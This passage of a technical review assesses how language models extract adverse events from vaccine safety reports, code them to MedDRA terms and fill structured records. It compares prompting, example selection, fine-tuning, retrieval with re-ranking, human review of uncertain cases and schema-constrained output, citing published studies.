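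No prompting method was best on all seven datasets. The best combination used a prompt graph on three datasets, few-shot prompting on two, and one-shot and chain-of-thought prompting on one each. Prompt graphs were slower than few-shot prompting, averaging 37.6 seconds per report against 4.5. Processing 100,000 reports one at a time would take about 43 days with prompt graphs and five days with few-shot prompting.

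The choice of model mattered little above a certain size. With the best prompting method for each model, the average scores by group were:

| Group | Parameters | Average score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Over 150 billion | 0.78 (0.74 to 0.83) |
| Medium | 40 to 150 billion | 0.77 (0.73 to 0.82) |
| Small | 4 to 40 billion | 0.77 (0.73 to 0.81) |
| Tiny | Up to 4 billion | 0.57 (0.50 to 0.65) |
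| Specialized for medicine | 27 to 70 billion | 0.73 (0.68 to 0.78) |

Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) ranked first overall. Its average of 0.80 was practically the same as the 0.81 of Llama 4 Maverick (402 billion parameters). The medical models did no better than the general ones.

*Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (2025), which covers a competition on extracting medical orders from conversations between doctors and patients, seems to conflict with this result. It reports a correlation of 0.981 between the size of an open-weight model and its accuracy with few-shot prompting. The two results are compatible if most of the improvement comes from moving up from the smallest models. The top-ranked entries used closed models with detailed instructions and no examples, so good instructions can make examples unnecessary for a strong enough model.

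In Spaanderman and colleagues' study, the models' best scores were close to the level of agreement between human annotators. For example, the best score was 0.81 for melanoma reports, where annotator agreement was 0.76, and 0.85 for brain scans, where it was 0.88. The comparison slightly favours the models, because they were scored against the agreed answer and the annotators against one another. Scores for some fields stayed low whatever the prompt. The best combination scored 0.30 at identifying whether a melanoma report was a revision of an earlier one, compared with annotator agreement of 0.59.

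These results all come from documents that specialists wrote, mostly with a predictable set of fields. Patients' accounts of vaccine reactions are less regular, and none of the seven datasets involved coding to a dictionary. The study is therefore better evidence of which prompting methods to try than of how accurate they will be.

### Which examples to choose

Spaanderman and colleagues picked their examples at random. In *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports*, Mouheb, Pomp and colleagues (2026) tested whether better-chosen examples help, using Llama 3.1 70B on 947 Dutch reports from a memory clinic. These are probably almost the same reports as the brain scan reports in the larger study, which came from the same center, so the two studies are not fully independent.

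The researchers split the reports in half at random ten times, took examples from one half and scored the model on the other. Apart from the zero-shot condition, every prompt had three examples, chosen in one of four ways:

- Random: three different reports each time.
- Fixed: a hand-picked set that covered common values, rare cases and missing information.
- Word overlap: the three reports that shared the most vocabulary with the one to process.
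- Meaning: the three reports whose embeddings were closest to it.

| Result | Zero-shot | Random | Fixed | Word overlap | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of brain infarcts, accuracy | 66% | 73% | 76% | 81% | 78% |
| Number of microbleeds, accuracy | 80% | 92% | 93% | 92% | 92% |
| Mention of "splinter" infarcts, balanced accuracy | 66% | 75% | 80% | 86% | 82% |
| Fazekas score (a standard rating of white-matter damage), balanced accuracy | 94% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
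| Infarct location, text similarity | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Empty outputs per test half | 13.0 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Examples improved extraction most where the model had done worst, particularly with counts. When zero-shot Llama gave a number, it was usually right. Most of its errors came from confusing "zero" with "not mentioned", and an example can show which convention to follow. Extraction of the Fazekas score, which radiologists write in a standard way, had little room to improve, and extraction of free-text fields didn't improve at all.

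The empty outputs came instead from an instruction in the prompt to return nothing if the input wasn't a valid radiology report. Without examples, the model rejected about 13 of the roughly 474 genuine reports in each test. Adding similar reports with their answers to the prompt cut that to about two. A vaccine-report tool with a similar instruction could also discard short or oddly written narratives.

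Across all fields, random examples were not significantly better than none, while the other three methods were. Choosing examples by word overlap had the best average rank and was significantly better than random choice, but not significantly better than the hand-picked set. This result is useful for an institution with few annotated reports, because a hand-picked set needs only three good examples, while choosing by similarity needs a pool of hundreds to search.

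The measure of word overlap was Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two reports share divided by the total number of distinct words across the two. "Arm sore after flu shot" and "arm on fire after flu shot" share four of seven words, so their similarity is 0.57. "Shoulder burning since vaccination" describes much the same thing as "arm on fire after flu shot", but their similarity is zero because they have no words in common. The method suits reports by radiologists at one clinic, who reuse the same terms and sometimes the same template, but it may work less well for reports by patients.

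*Leveraging ChatGPT in Pharmacovigilance Event Extraction* (Sun, Pergola and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing examples, using text closer to safety reports. Its dataset has about 5,000 sentences from published medical reports, annotated with the patient, treatment and effect. The best zero-shot prompt, which explained every field in detail, gave ChatGPT an exact-match F1 of 34.8. With five random examples, F1 rose to 58.3, and with five chosen by matching words, it rose to 60.4. Choosing by embedding similarity gave 56.9, slightly worse than random.

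Those scores are for the main fields, and the differences between selection methods are small for a single test. Choosing examples by matching words helped more with details such as the patient's age or the route of administration, raising F1 from 60.3 with random examples to 67.4. Sun and colleagues found that the word-matching method tended to retrieve sentences that named the same drugs, while the embedding method favored sentences with a similar structure. They think examples that name the same drugs are more instructive. For vaccine reports, the equivalent would be to pick examples about the same vaccine or symptoms.

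### How many examples, and in what order

More examples cover more situations, but each one lengthens the prompt. In the brain-scan study, three examples added only 7% to the processing time. The longest VAERS descriptions run to about 8,000 tokens, so using three of them as examples would add about 24,000 tokens to the prompt. An institution can usually shorten a long report to the passage that the example needs to show.

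The best number of examples varies from task to task. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Rare Disease Named Entity Recognition* (2025) tests each selection method with nine different numbers of examples between one and 16. Models that accept long inputs allow far more. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that using hundreds or thousands of examples has consistently improved results on complex reasoning tasks. None of the studies discussed here tested whether this holds for adverse events. As examples, 300 short reports of about 150 tokens each, including answers, would take up about 45,000 tokens.

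The same review lists the order of the examples among the factors that affect accuracy. Three examples can appear in six orders and five in 120, so testing every order soon takes too many runs. *Data-Efficient Biomedical In-Context Learning* (2025) plots the scores for every possible order of the chosen examples, and *OptiSeq* (2025) proposes a way to pick an order for each input. A simpler precaution is to run the same test reports with a few different orders. If the scores move by several points, a gain of that size from some other change to the prompt may be due to chance.

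### Copying from the examples

A model can also copy an example's content instead of following its pattern. With the few-shot prompt above, it might add Headache to a report that mentions no headache, or give "Sunday" as the start of an event with no date. If every example contains an adverse event, the model may also be more likely to extract one from a report that has none, so the third example has an empty list.

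There is little evidence on how often models copy terms from the prompt's examples in medical extraction. Mouheb and colleagues saw occasional invented values even with the best examples, but attribute them mainly to the model confusing one concept with another or inferring a score from its general knowledge. An institution can look for copying by checking whether the model extracts the examples' terms from other reports more often after the examples are added, and whether the text of those reports supports them.

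Choosing examples by similarity adds a risk with VAERS, because the most similar report may be an earlier version of the same case. The model could then copy the earlier answer and score well without using the new text. Researchers testing this method have to keep all reports on one patient together, either in the example pool or in the test set.

Using real narratives as examples also puts one patient's details into the prompt for another patient's report. This matters mainly with a hosted model, and invented examples avoid it.

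### When fine-tuning does better

With enough annotated text, fine-tuned models were more accurate than prompted ones in both studies that compared them directly. On the VAERS reports, GPT-4 reached a relaxed F1 of 0.736 with Hu and colleagues' best prompt, while BioClinicalBERT, a small model adapted to clinical notes, reached 0.802 after fine-tuning. In Sun and colleagues' study, a fine-tuned Flan-T5, also much smaller than ChatGPT, scored an exact-match F1 of 70.8, against 60.4 for ChatGPT with word-matched examples.

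The number of reports can be a misleading guide to whether there is enough data. Hu and colleagues had only 91 reports, but the reports are long, so the training portion contained 1,193 annotated phrases. Sun and colleagues trained on about 2,900 sentences. Fine-tuning on a small set can also worsen a model's results. In the AE-GPT study, fine-tuning on 72 reports improved GPT-3.5 but made Llama 2 worse.

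Sun and colleagues found that adding training text generated by ChatGPT did not improve extraction. They had ChatGPT write about 2,500 annotated sentences and added them to the real ones. Flan-T5's exact-match F1, counted here over all fields, fell slightly, from 74.5 to 73.1. After they filtered out the sentences with doubtful annotations, it recovered only to about its original level. Without further guidance, ChatGPT also tended to omit the drug name or to use a few drugs, such as ibuprofen, too often.

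The large models in both comparisons date from 2022 and 2023, so the gap may be smaller now. Fine-tuned models are also harder to update when an institution changes its rules. If a safety office decides that physiotherapy no longer counts as an event, it can change one example and one line of instructions in a prompt, then rerun its test reports. With a fine-tuned model, it has to correct the annotations and train again.

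## Can a model choose the right MedDRA term?

After extraction has produced a phrase such as "arm on fire", a person or program must choose one of MedDRA's roughly 80,000 current Lowest Level Terms (LLTs) to represent it. A language model can write a term from memory, choose from a short list in the prompt, or rank candidates that a search program has found in the dictionary. Published scores for these methods range from under 40% to 99.9%, mostly because the tests differed in difficulty.

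### Writing a term from memory

The simplest approach is to prompt the model for the MedDRA term and code for a phrase such as "arm on fire", but nothing then limits its answer to entries that exist. Codes are a bigger risk than names because they are eight-digit numbers with no medical meaning in the digits (Memory impairment is 10027175), so a model that recalls only part of a code can't work out the rest.

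In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) measured how often models invent codes for phrases in hospital discharge summaries. They used SNOMED CT, a vocabulary hospitals use for clinical records, rather than MedDRA. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all closed models since replaced by newer versions. Even when the researchers marked the phrases in advance and the models had only to supply codes, the codes did not exist in 14% of answers from GPT-5.2, 14% from Opus and 19% from Sonnet. GPT-5.2 was right in 30% of its answers, Opus in 45% and Sonnet in 39%.

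Short laboratory abbreviations such as "MCV", a measure of red blood cell size, led to the most invented codes. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with a code from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests. Another 3–5% of the distinct codes were real but retired.

The figures for invented codes are more trustworthy than those for accuracy, because whether a code exists doesn't depend on the reference standard. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing coding system, and they used that system to help build the reference standard. They acknowledge that this favors their product in the accuracy comparison.

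Software can catch most of these errors. A SNOMED CT code ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits, and most of the invented codes had the wrong one. For MedDRA, the software only needs to ask the model for the term's name, look it up in the current dictionary, and reject any name without a match. The lookup also supplies the term's code and shows whether the term is still current, but it can't catch a real term chosen for the wrong event.

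The one comparison of memory and retrieval on MedDRA itself is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Unlocking Historical Clinical Trial Data with ALIGN* (Seedat, Tozzi and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the University of Cambridge and AstraZeneca coded patients' medical histories from 22 trials in rheumatoid arthritis and lupus. GPT-4o mini found the right High Level Term for 53–57% of entries without retrieval, and for 86–91% when the prompt included candidate terms from a search of the dictionary.

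However, the entries were already Preferred Terms (PTs). The model received a term like "Pyrexia" and had to name the groups above it, which MedDRA fixes in advance. Kefala and colleagues did the same job with a lookup table instead of a model. A lookup can still go wrong, because one PT can belong to several organ classes, of which MedDRA marks one as primary. Their program kept whichever link came last in the file, which in practice was a secondary one. The ALIGN result is good evidence that models recall MedDRA's structure poorly, but it doesn't measure how well any method codes a patient's own words.

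### Choosing from a short list

A short list of terms in the prompt removes most of the difficulty. The best-known test on VAERS reports is the study by He and colleagues that introduced SYMPCODER (a set of 487 annotated reports) and a prompting method called Task as Context (TACO).

A TACO prompt contains the narrative, a list of MedDRA terms, and an instruction to find the words in the narrative that indicate each term. The model returns JSON in a form like this:

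```
{"Erythema": ["redness"],
 "Pain in extremity": ["sore arm"],
 "Pruritus": ["none"]}
```

The researchers compared this with a two-step prompt, which told the model to list all the symptoms first and then match them to MedDRA terms. The table shows precision and recall for the terms, counting only exact matches.

| Model | Weights | Precision, two steps | Precision, TACO | Recall, two steps | Recall, TACO |
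|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackalope-7B | Open | 0.874 | 0.763 | 0.841 | 0.827 |
| Llama 2 13B | Open | 0.765 | 0.886 | 0.582 | 0.875 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.814 | 0.867 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Closed | 0.887 | 0.999 | 0.867 | 0.998 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 0.912 | 0.995 | 0.896 | 0.994 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.999 when each prompt listed the MedDRA terms that VAERS coders had already assigned to that report. For the invented flu-shot narrative, the prompt would have offered Pain in extremity and Dizziness, and the model would only have had to match "woozy" to Dizziness. The score doesn't show that the problem is solved, because a new report arrives without such a list, and producing it is the coder's job.

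The instructions may also have raised the scores. They required the model to keep the list's order and to write "none" for any term with no matching words. If the scoring counted those entries as matches, a model could get a nearly perfect score by copying the list.

Jackalope-7B, a small model built on Mistral 7B, did worse with TACO, with precision falling from 0.874 to 0.763. He et al. suggest that small models cope better with one step at a time, but Llama 2 13B, also fairly small, improved by a similar amount. Another possible cause of Llama's poor two-step recall is the 256-token limit on answers, which may have cut off some two-step answers because they are longer.

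One printed example shows problems that the term scores don't measure. A patient had a temperature of 103.2°F a day after vaccination, then a rash that was gone by Friday. Jackalope listed "lack of appetite" and "no rash" as evidence for Pyrexia. GPT-4o found the rash but also gave "no rash" as evidence for it. The reference standard counts the patient's runny nose as an event because the VAERS coder included it, although the report describes a cold that had lasted about three weeks and may have started before the vaccination. A model that left out the runny nose would have lost a point.

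The team dropped 23 of the original 500 reports, partly because the graduate students who annotated them had only basic clinical knowledge. That should leave 477 reports, but the study gives 487. The ten extra reports would hardly change the scores.

The TACO task is closer to checking MedDRA terms than to choosing them. Given a report and its published terms, a model can find the words that support each term, a link the public VAERS files don't record. A reviewer could then look first at the terms with no supporting words.

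### Searching the dictionary first

For new reports, a program has to make the short list itself. Putting the whole dictionary in the prompt instead would make the model process about 400,000 tokens, at about five per entry, for every batch of phrases. Most systems search the dictionary first (retrieval) and then have a model put the results in order (re-ranking).

A search can compare spelling or meaning. To compare meaning, the program computes and stores an embedding for every dictionary entry once, then computes one for the new phrase and returns the entries with the highest cosine similarity. For "arm on fire", a search by spelling is unlikely to find anything useful, while a search by meaning might return Burning sensation, Pain in extremity and Injection site pain.

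The winning entry in the 2025 competition on coding patients' forum posts, by Douglas, used both. It worked as follows:

1. Expand the dictionary. Douglas linked the MedDRA entries to concepts in the UMLS and added synonyms from SNOMED CT and the Consumer Health Vocabulary, which gave 127,919 expressions for 48,315 concepts.
2. Search it four ways. One search compared short strings of letters, which helps with misspellings. Three others used different embedding models. Each returned its 100 best concepts.
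3. Merge the results. Each concept got a score based on its rank in the spelling search and its best rank in the three meaning searches.
4. Filter them. A small model, BioRedditBERT, processed the phrase and each candidate together and discarded the least likely. The program then replaced the remaining concepts with their MedDRA terms, dropped the outdated ones and kept at most 300.
5. Rank them. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the phrase, the sentences around it, the candidates, MedDRA's rules for choosing terms and some worked examples. It returned the list positions of the ten best terms.

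The merging in step 3 uses a simple formula:

score = 1 / (60 + rank by spelling) + 1 / (60 + rank by meaning)

A concept that comes first in one search and tenth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307. A concept that comes third in both searches scores 2/63, or 0.0317. The formula therefore favors concepts that both kinds of search rank fairly high.

Step 5 prevents invented terms because the model returns positions in a list, and a program can reject any position that is out of range. The prompt also instructed Gemini to use the surrounding sentences only to clarify the phrase, and not to add a diagnosis, cause or severity that the patient hadn't mentioned.

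Douglas tested the steps separately on a set of longer phrases with less common meanings. The search results included the right concept for 94% of the phrases, but the full system ranked the right term first for 35.5%, so most errors came from choosing among the candidates. Without Gemini, the share with the right term first fell to 23.4%, and the share with it in the first ten fell from 80.5% to 60.6%. BioRedditBERT ranked the right term first no more often than the merged search results did.

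Retrieval can fail if the search is too narrow. Born and colleagues also tested retrieval, using a small general-purpose embedding model and only five candidates per phrase. Invented codes almost disappeared, with one from each Claude model and none from GPT-5.2. But F1 was only 19–23%, compared with 44–61% when the same models found the phrases and coded them from memory. On another measure, based on the overlap between the text coded to each concept, retrieval scored slightly higher than memory, but both were below 15%. The researchers didn't try to improve the search, so the result reflects that setup more than retrieval in general.

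### Coding unfamiliar phrases

Mollá and colleagues organized the competition that Douglas entered, and eight teams submitted entries to its final test. The test phrases were chosen because they looked unlike known wording. About 72% of the correct terms did not appear in the training data, compared with 16% in the practice test that teams used during development.

| System | What made the final choice | Practice test, first choice | Final test, first choice | Final test, within five |
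|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoLink (Douglas) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, closed | 65% | 39.8% | 78.3% |
| NoviceTrio | Three closed models | 77% | 34.9% | 67.5% |
| SapBERT, not fine-tuned (organizers' baseline) | Open-weight embedding model | 35% | 32.5% | 66.3% |
| Scaler | Fine-tuned SapBERT, open-weight | – | 22.9% | 39.2% |
| Keyword search (organizers' baseline) | No language model | 29% | 12.1% | 13.3% |

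Douglas got 33 of only 83 scored phrases right (39.8%, 95% Wilson interval 30% to 51%). NoviceTrio got 29 right and the SapBERT baseline 27. The organizers found no statistically significant difference between the top two teams or between them and SapBERT, and declared the two teams joint winners.

SapBERT did surprisingly well for a model with about 109 million parameters that runs on an ordinary computer. Its developers trained it to give medical synonyms similar embeddings, and the baseline used it to return the MedDRA terms closest to each phrase, without training on the task. Its result may be somewhat inflated, because SapBERT was also one of the models that suggested candidate terms to the annotators.

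Several teams that had done much better than SapBERT during practice did worse than it on the final test. Two of them fell from 79% and 80% to 22% and 18%. The organizers suggest that fine-tuning made the systems good at terms that appeared in their training data. The original training text of the large commercial models may also have included the older data set and its answers. It can't have included the answers to the final test, which the annotators had only just written.

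NoviceTrio's own analysis supports the first explanation. In *A Hybrid System for Comprehensive and Consistent Automated MedDRA Coding*, Naskar, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned MedGemma 27B, an open-weight medical model from Google, to write the MedDRA term for a phrase. A program then replaced the model's answer with the dictionary entry closest in spelling. They combined this with five simpler methods, such as matching word stems and expanding acronyms.

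Adding MedGemma raised accuracy on the practice test from 27% to 77%. But 31% of the practice phrases were identical to phrases in the training data, and none of the final test phrases were. On the final test, the same combination got 16 of 83 phrases right (19%). Two rounds of re-ranking raised that to 29 (35%). GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did the first round, and Grok joined them for the second.

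Fine-tuning also seems to have hurt SapBERT. *SCaLER@ALTA 2025* (Babasaheb and Madasamy, 2025) describes a system built entirely from open-weight models, including a version of SapBERT trained on the competition's phrases and then again on the wrong terms it had ranked above the right ones. This version got 19 of the final phrases right, eight fewer than the original. It ranked the right term in its top ten 48% of the time, compared with 73% for the original.

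The same pair built a second system, which they tested only on development data. It searched by spelling, keywords and meaning, then re-ranked the 50 best candidates with a fine-tuned PubMedBERT, another small open-weight model. It put the right term first more often than the fine-tuned SapBERT did (38% against 33%), but put it in the first ten much less often (46% against 85%). Many of the right terms probably never reached the re-ranker, because the system weighted spelling three times and keywords twice as heavily as meaning when it combined the searches.

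### Errors and repeats in the training data

The competition's training data had labeling errors that would matter to anyone fine-tuning a model. Douglas found "General weakness in my calves" labeled Flatulence and "mood swings" labeled Pain in fingers. He corrected 81 of the 4,200 training labels and 18 of the 849 validation labels, about 2% of each.

That is a small share, but it affects the measured search results. The search missed the labeled concept for 2.5% of the training phrases before the corrections and 0.9% after, so most of the apparent misses were errors in the labels. He corrected only clear and repeated mistakes, so others may remain.

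The official validation set also shared 219 of its 288 different terms (76%) with the training set, and 35% of its phrases matched a training phrase word for word. Douglas therefore chose between versions of his system using a separate set of 486 phrases with rarer concepts, which may be why his scores dropped less than most on the final test.

### When several terms are nearly the same

Douglas's system ranked the right term first for 33 phrases and in the top five for 65. Some of the 32 cases where the right term ranked second to fifth would be real mistakes, such as choosing a symptom in the wrong part of the body. Others are choices between entries that mean the same thing.

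MedDRA contains both "Night sweats" and "Night sweat", and Naskar and colleagues describe pairs like this as one of their main difficulties. In one of Douglas's examples, six of the top ten candidates are terms for urinary retention. His prompt included rules for breaking such ties. For example, if two terms differ only in spelling, the model should choose the one closer to the patient's wording, then the British spelling, then the one earlier in the list. The last two rules have no medical basis, and another organization could reasonably choose differently.

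The organizers' scoring counted any other entry as wrong, however close in meaning. It also compared code numbers, and one name can have several at different levels of the hierarchy. In those cases, the two baselines listed the numbers in random order, so they could find the right name and still be marked wrong.

The teams did not publish PT-level scores, which would have been higher and more relevant to VAERS. The published results are not enough to tell how much higher.

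Human coders also disagree with each other. They differed on 12% of events in the trial comparison that Schroll and colleagues found. Nobody has reported how often human coders agree on these 83 phrases, so there is no human score to compare with the 39.8%. Douglas concludes that his system is good at listing candidate terms but still needs a person to choose from the list.

### Ordinary phrases and a newer model

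Accuracy is much higher on phrases that weren't chosen for their difficulty. *AskGLP1* (Xue, Somani and colleagues, 2026) collected Reddit posts and WebMD reviews about semaglutide, tirzepatide and similar drugs for diabetes and weight loss. To code each side effect, BioLORD-2023, an open-weight medical embedding model, found the 10 closest of the 82,124 LLTs in MedDRA 29.1. GPT-6 Luna, a closed model from OpenAI, then read the phrase in its sentence and picked one of the ten, or none.

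Annotators agreed with the chosen term for 96 of 100 side effects, with a 95% interval of 90% to 98%. But the annotators chose from the same ten candidates as the model, so a case where the search had missed the best term could still count as correct. The researchers checked for this on people's reasons for taking the drug, which they also coded to MedDRA. Agreement there was 89 of 100, but accuracy fell to 81% when a missing term counted as an error. They give no such figure for side effects.

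The phrases were also easier. About a third of the Reddit posts with side effects mention nausea, which is itself a MedDRA term. The rise from 40% to 96% can't be attributed to GPT-6 Luna, because the phrases, the candidates and the scoring all differ between the two studies.

When the researchers doubled the number of candidate terms from 10 to 20 on 1,000 development cases, the model chose one of the added terms only 3.4% of the time. Two identical runs with 10 candidates disagreed 3.2% of the time, so the longer list made little difference beyond normal variation. With the "none" option, phrases such as "food noise" (constant thoughts about eating) stayed uncoded but were kept in the patient's words. Each phrase gets only one code, so the extraction step has to split phrases that name several events.

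### Which parts can run locally?

All the embedding models described here are small, and most are open-weight. Douglas ran his three, which have 109 to 435 million parameters, on a single consumer graphics card. Wada and colleagues adapted GLuCoSE v2, a Japanese embedding model with 130 million parameters, and describe it as light enough to run without a graphics card.

They also tested how much a company's past coding improves the search, using 10,664 pairs of expressions and LLTs from Shionogi. When GLuCoSE v2 searched only the dictionary, its first 20 results included the right term for 64% of the expressions. This rose to 91% after they added about 50,000 of the company's past pairings to the search and fine-tuned the model.

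Nearly all of the gain came from the past pairings. Fine-tuning made no significant difference to how often the right term was in the first 20 results. With 10,000 pairings, even Word2Vec, an embedding method from 2013 and the weakest in the study, beat GLuCoSE v2 without pairings. An institution with a few years of coded reports can therefore improve its search without training a model, provided the old codes are reliable, because the search will repeat any errors in them.

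The final ranking is harder to do locally. Wada and colleagues took 195 expressions for which the search had ranked the right term between 20th and 100th. They gave several models the 100 candidates for each expression and counted how often each model moved the right term into the top 20.

| Ranking method | Weights | Right term in first 20 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | – | 18% (12 to 23) |
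| Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B | Open | 45% (38 to 52) |
| Llama 3.1 Swallow 70B | Open | 52% (45 to 59) |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 66% (60 to 73) |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 70% (63 to 76) |

The closed models were significantly better than the open ones, but the larger model of each pair was not significantly better than the smaller. The researchers ran the Llama models in a compressed form, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy.

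The practical difference is smaller than it looks in the table. The right term ranked between 20th and 100th for about 4.6% of all expressions. If re-ranking moved 70% of those terms into the first 20 without making other rankings worse, the share in the first 20 would rise from 90.8% to about 94%. With the larger Llama model, it would be about 93%. The study didn't test whether re-ranking makes other rankings worse, or how the system performs on another company's data.

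In the competition and in AskGLP1, closed models also made the final choice. None of these studies tried a current open-weight model for that step. Using a closed model means sending at least the phrase and the candidate terms to an outside provider. Douglas also sent surrounding sentences, as did Xue and colleagues. These sentences help the model work out what the patient meant, but they are more likely to contain personal details.

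### Passing doubtful cases to a person

A coding tool is more useful if it identifies its doubtful answers so that a person can review them. Seedat and colleagues designed ALIGN to do this. It gathers candidates from a keyword search, an embedding search and the model's own suggestions. In a separate request, the model compares each candidate's official description with the original entry, and the program discards those that don't fit.

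The remaining candidates become a multiple-choice question with a "None" option. The researchers restrict the model to answering with one letter and record the probability it gives to each. From these probabilities, p₁, p₂ and so on, the program calculates the entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If the model gives one letter nearly all the probability, the entropy H is close to zero. If it splits the probability evenly among four letters, H is about 1.39 (using natural logarithms), and the program sends the case to a person. Each institution sets the cutoff based on how many cases its staff can review.

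Seedat and colleagues simulated sending uncertain cases to a person, using drug names coded to the ATC classification, a standard list of medicines grouped by use and chemistry. Without review, ALIGN with GPT-4o mini chose the right code for 72–73% of the names at the most detailed level tested. Accuracy rose to about 90% when the 30% most uncertain cases went to a person.

Part of that increase comes from the assumption that the reviewer is always right. Sending a random 30% of cases to a perfect reviewer would raise accuracy from 72% to about 80%. To reach 90%, ALIGN had to be right on about 86% of the cases it kept, so the entropy separated easier cases from harder ones.

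The researchers didn't run the simulation on MedDRA terms. The method might work less well there, because a model would also split its probability between near-synonyms. If it splits it between "Night sweats" and "Night sweat", the entropy is high even though both map to the same PT. Adding up the probabilities of LLTs that share a PT before calculating the entropy would avoid sending such cases for review.

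ALIGN cost $0.0007 per code with GPT-4o mini ($70 per 100,000 codes) and $0.02 per code with GPT-4o ($2,000 per 100,000). It used only closed models, but the method needs only the probability of each answer, which a locally run open-weight model also provides.

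## Can open-weight models fill in structured fields correctly and consistently?

Open-weight models usually return records in the required format, but the values they fill in are less reliable. In a test on prescription records from five clinics, the best model got about 87% of the records entirely right. There is no comparable published test on VAERS narratives, so the evidence comes from prescriptions, hospital notes and published case reports.

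### Why institutions run models locally

Privacy is the main reason to use open-weight models. Fei, Turali and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing Open-Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction across Heterogeneous EHR Systems*, considered only models they could install on their own servers, because US health-privacy rules kept them from using GPT-4 or Gemini. Klusty, Solie and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records*, describe a system at the University of Kentucky that keeps all patient data inside the institution. Clinicians choose the fields on a separate web page, which never receives patients' notes.

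In *Intelligent Framework for Adverse Drug Event Identification Using Large Language Models*, Ma, Wu and colleagues also value local models because they stay the same until the institution replaces them, citing the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 as an example. But they ran their own experiments through a cloud service because it was more efficient, an advantage that local users give up.

Cost is a weaker argument for open-weight models. The Kentucky system used QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that took up 71 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on a data-center graphics processor. Spaanderman and colleagues needed one to 16 newer processors, depending on the model. Hosted models can be as cheap as the one in the ALIGN study, so an office with few reports might never save enough to cover the price of a server.

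### How a schema works

JSON is a text format that pairs field names with values. A schema lists the fields a record may have, the type of value each one takes, and which fields are compulsory. Here is a simple schema for one adverse event:

```
{"type": "object",
 "required": ["words", "term", "began", "outcome"],
 "properties": {
   "words":   {"type": "string"},
   "term":    {"type": "string"},
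   "began":   {"type": ["string", "null"], "format": "date"},
   "outcome": {"enum": ["recovered", "not recovered",
                        "fatal", "unknown"]}}}
```

"Enum" introduces a closed list of answers, and "null" lets the model leave the date empty. In the Kentucky system, clinicians fill in a form with each field's name, description, type and limits, and the software writes the schema code for them.

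A developer can put the schema in the prompt, but models don't always follow it. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) describes local models that wrapped the JSON in formatting marks or added remarks, either of which can stop another program from reading it. OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B added the marks only occasionally, so a short trial might have missed the problem.

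Constrained generation prevents such errors. Before the model chooses each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid record and sets the probability of all others to zero. It then rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p over all allowed tokens)

The method can also turn "unknown" into a guess. If the schema allows only "recovered" and "not recovered", and the narrative doesn't mention recovery, the model might give 90% of the probability to "unknown", 7% to "recovered" and 3% to "not recovered". After the program blocks "unknown", the probability of "recovered" rises to 70%, and nothing in the finished record shows that the model had no basis for it. Every field that a reporter might leave out therefore needs an "unknown" or empty option.

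Schema constraints make records more usable. *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026) tested a system that converts clinical notes into FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records. When the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, removing the schema constraint lowered the share of valid records the most. Having the model repair invalid records raised that share by another 16 percentage points. The most common remaining error was a missed item, typically a rare abbreviation.

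### A valid record can still be wrong

Here is a possible record for the invented flu-shot narrative, in which the patient had the injection on Tuesday, October 6, woke on Wednesday with an arm "on fire", "felt woozy", and had no fever:

```
{"vaccination_date": "2026-10-06",
 "dose_ml": 0.5,
 "events": [
   {"words": "arm on fire", "term": "Pain in extremity",
    "began": "2026-10-07", "outcome": "unknown"},
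   {"words": "felt woozy", "term": "Dizziness",
    "began": "2026-10-09", "outcome": "unknown"},
   {"words": "fever", "term": "Pyrexia",
    "began": "2026-10-07", "outcome": "unknown"}]}
```

The record is valid JSON and fits the schema, but it has three errors. It dates the start of the wooziness to October 9, the date of the report, instead of October 7. It lists a dose of 0.5 mL, which is common for flu shots, but the reporter gave no dose. It also lists fever, which the reporter ruled out.

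Simple software checks would catch only some of these errors. A search for "0.5" in the narrative would expose the invented dose. The wrong date would pass a check that onset falls between vaccination and report. The fever would pass a check that the quoted words appear in the narrative, because "fever" appears there, after "no".

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured the gap between valid and correct records for 21 models. The main test had 5,000 questions about short encyclopedia passages, each with a schema for the answer. These are some of the results:

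| Model | Weights | Output fits the schema | Values exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | Open | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open | 97.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 94.5% | 79.8% |
| gpt-oss 20B | Open | 85.8% | 69.3% |

The best open-weight models matched GPT-5.4, so in this test an institution could have run one locally without losing accuracy. The researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the models may do better in normal use. The scoring was also strict. "United States" counted as wrong if the reference was "American", and a record that broke the schema scored zero on every value.

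The models did far worse on long meeting transcripts, where the best score for exact values was 23.7%. On those transcripts, enforcing the schema during generation changed the share of correct values by only −0.7 to +3.3 points in tests with three closed models.

### Prescriptions from five clinics

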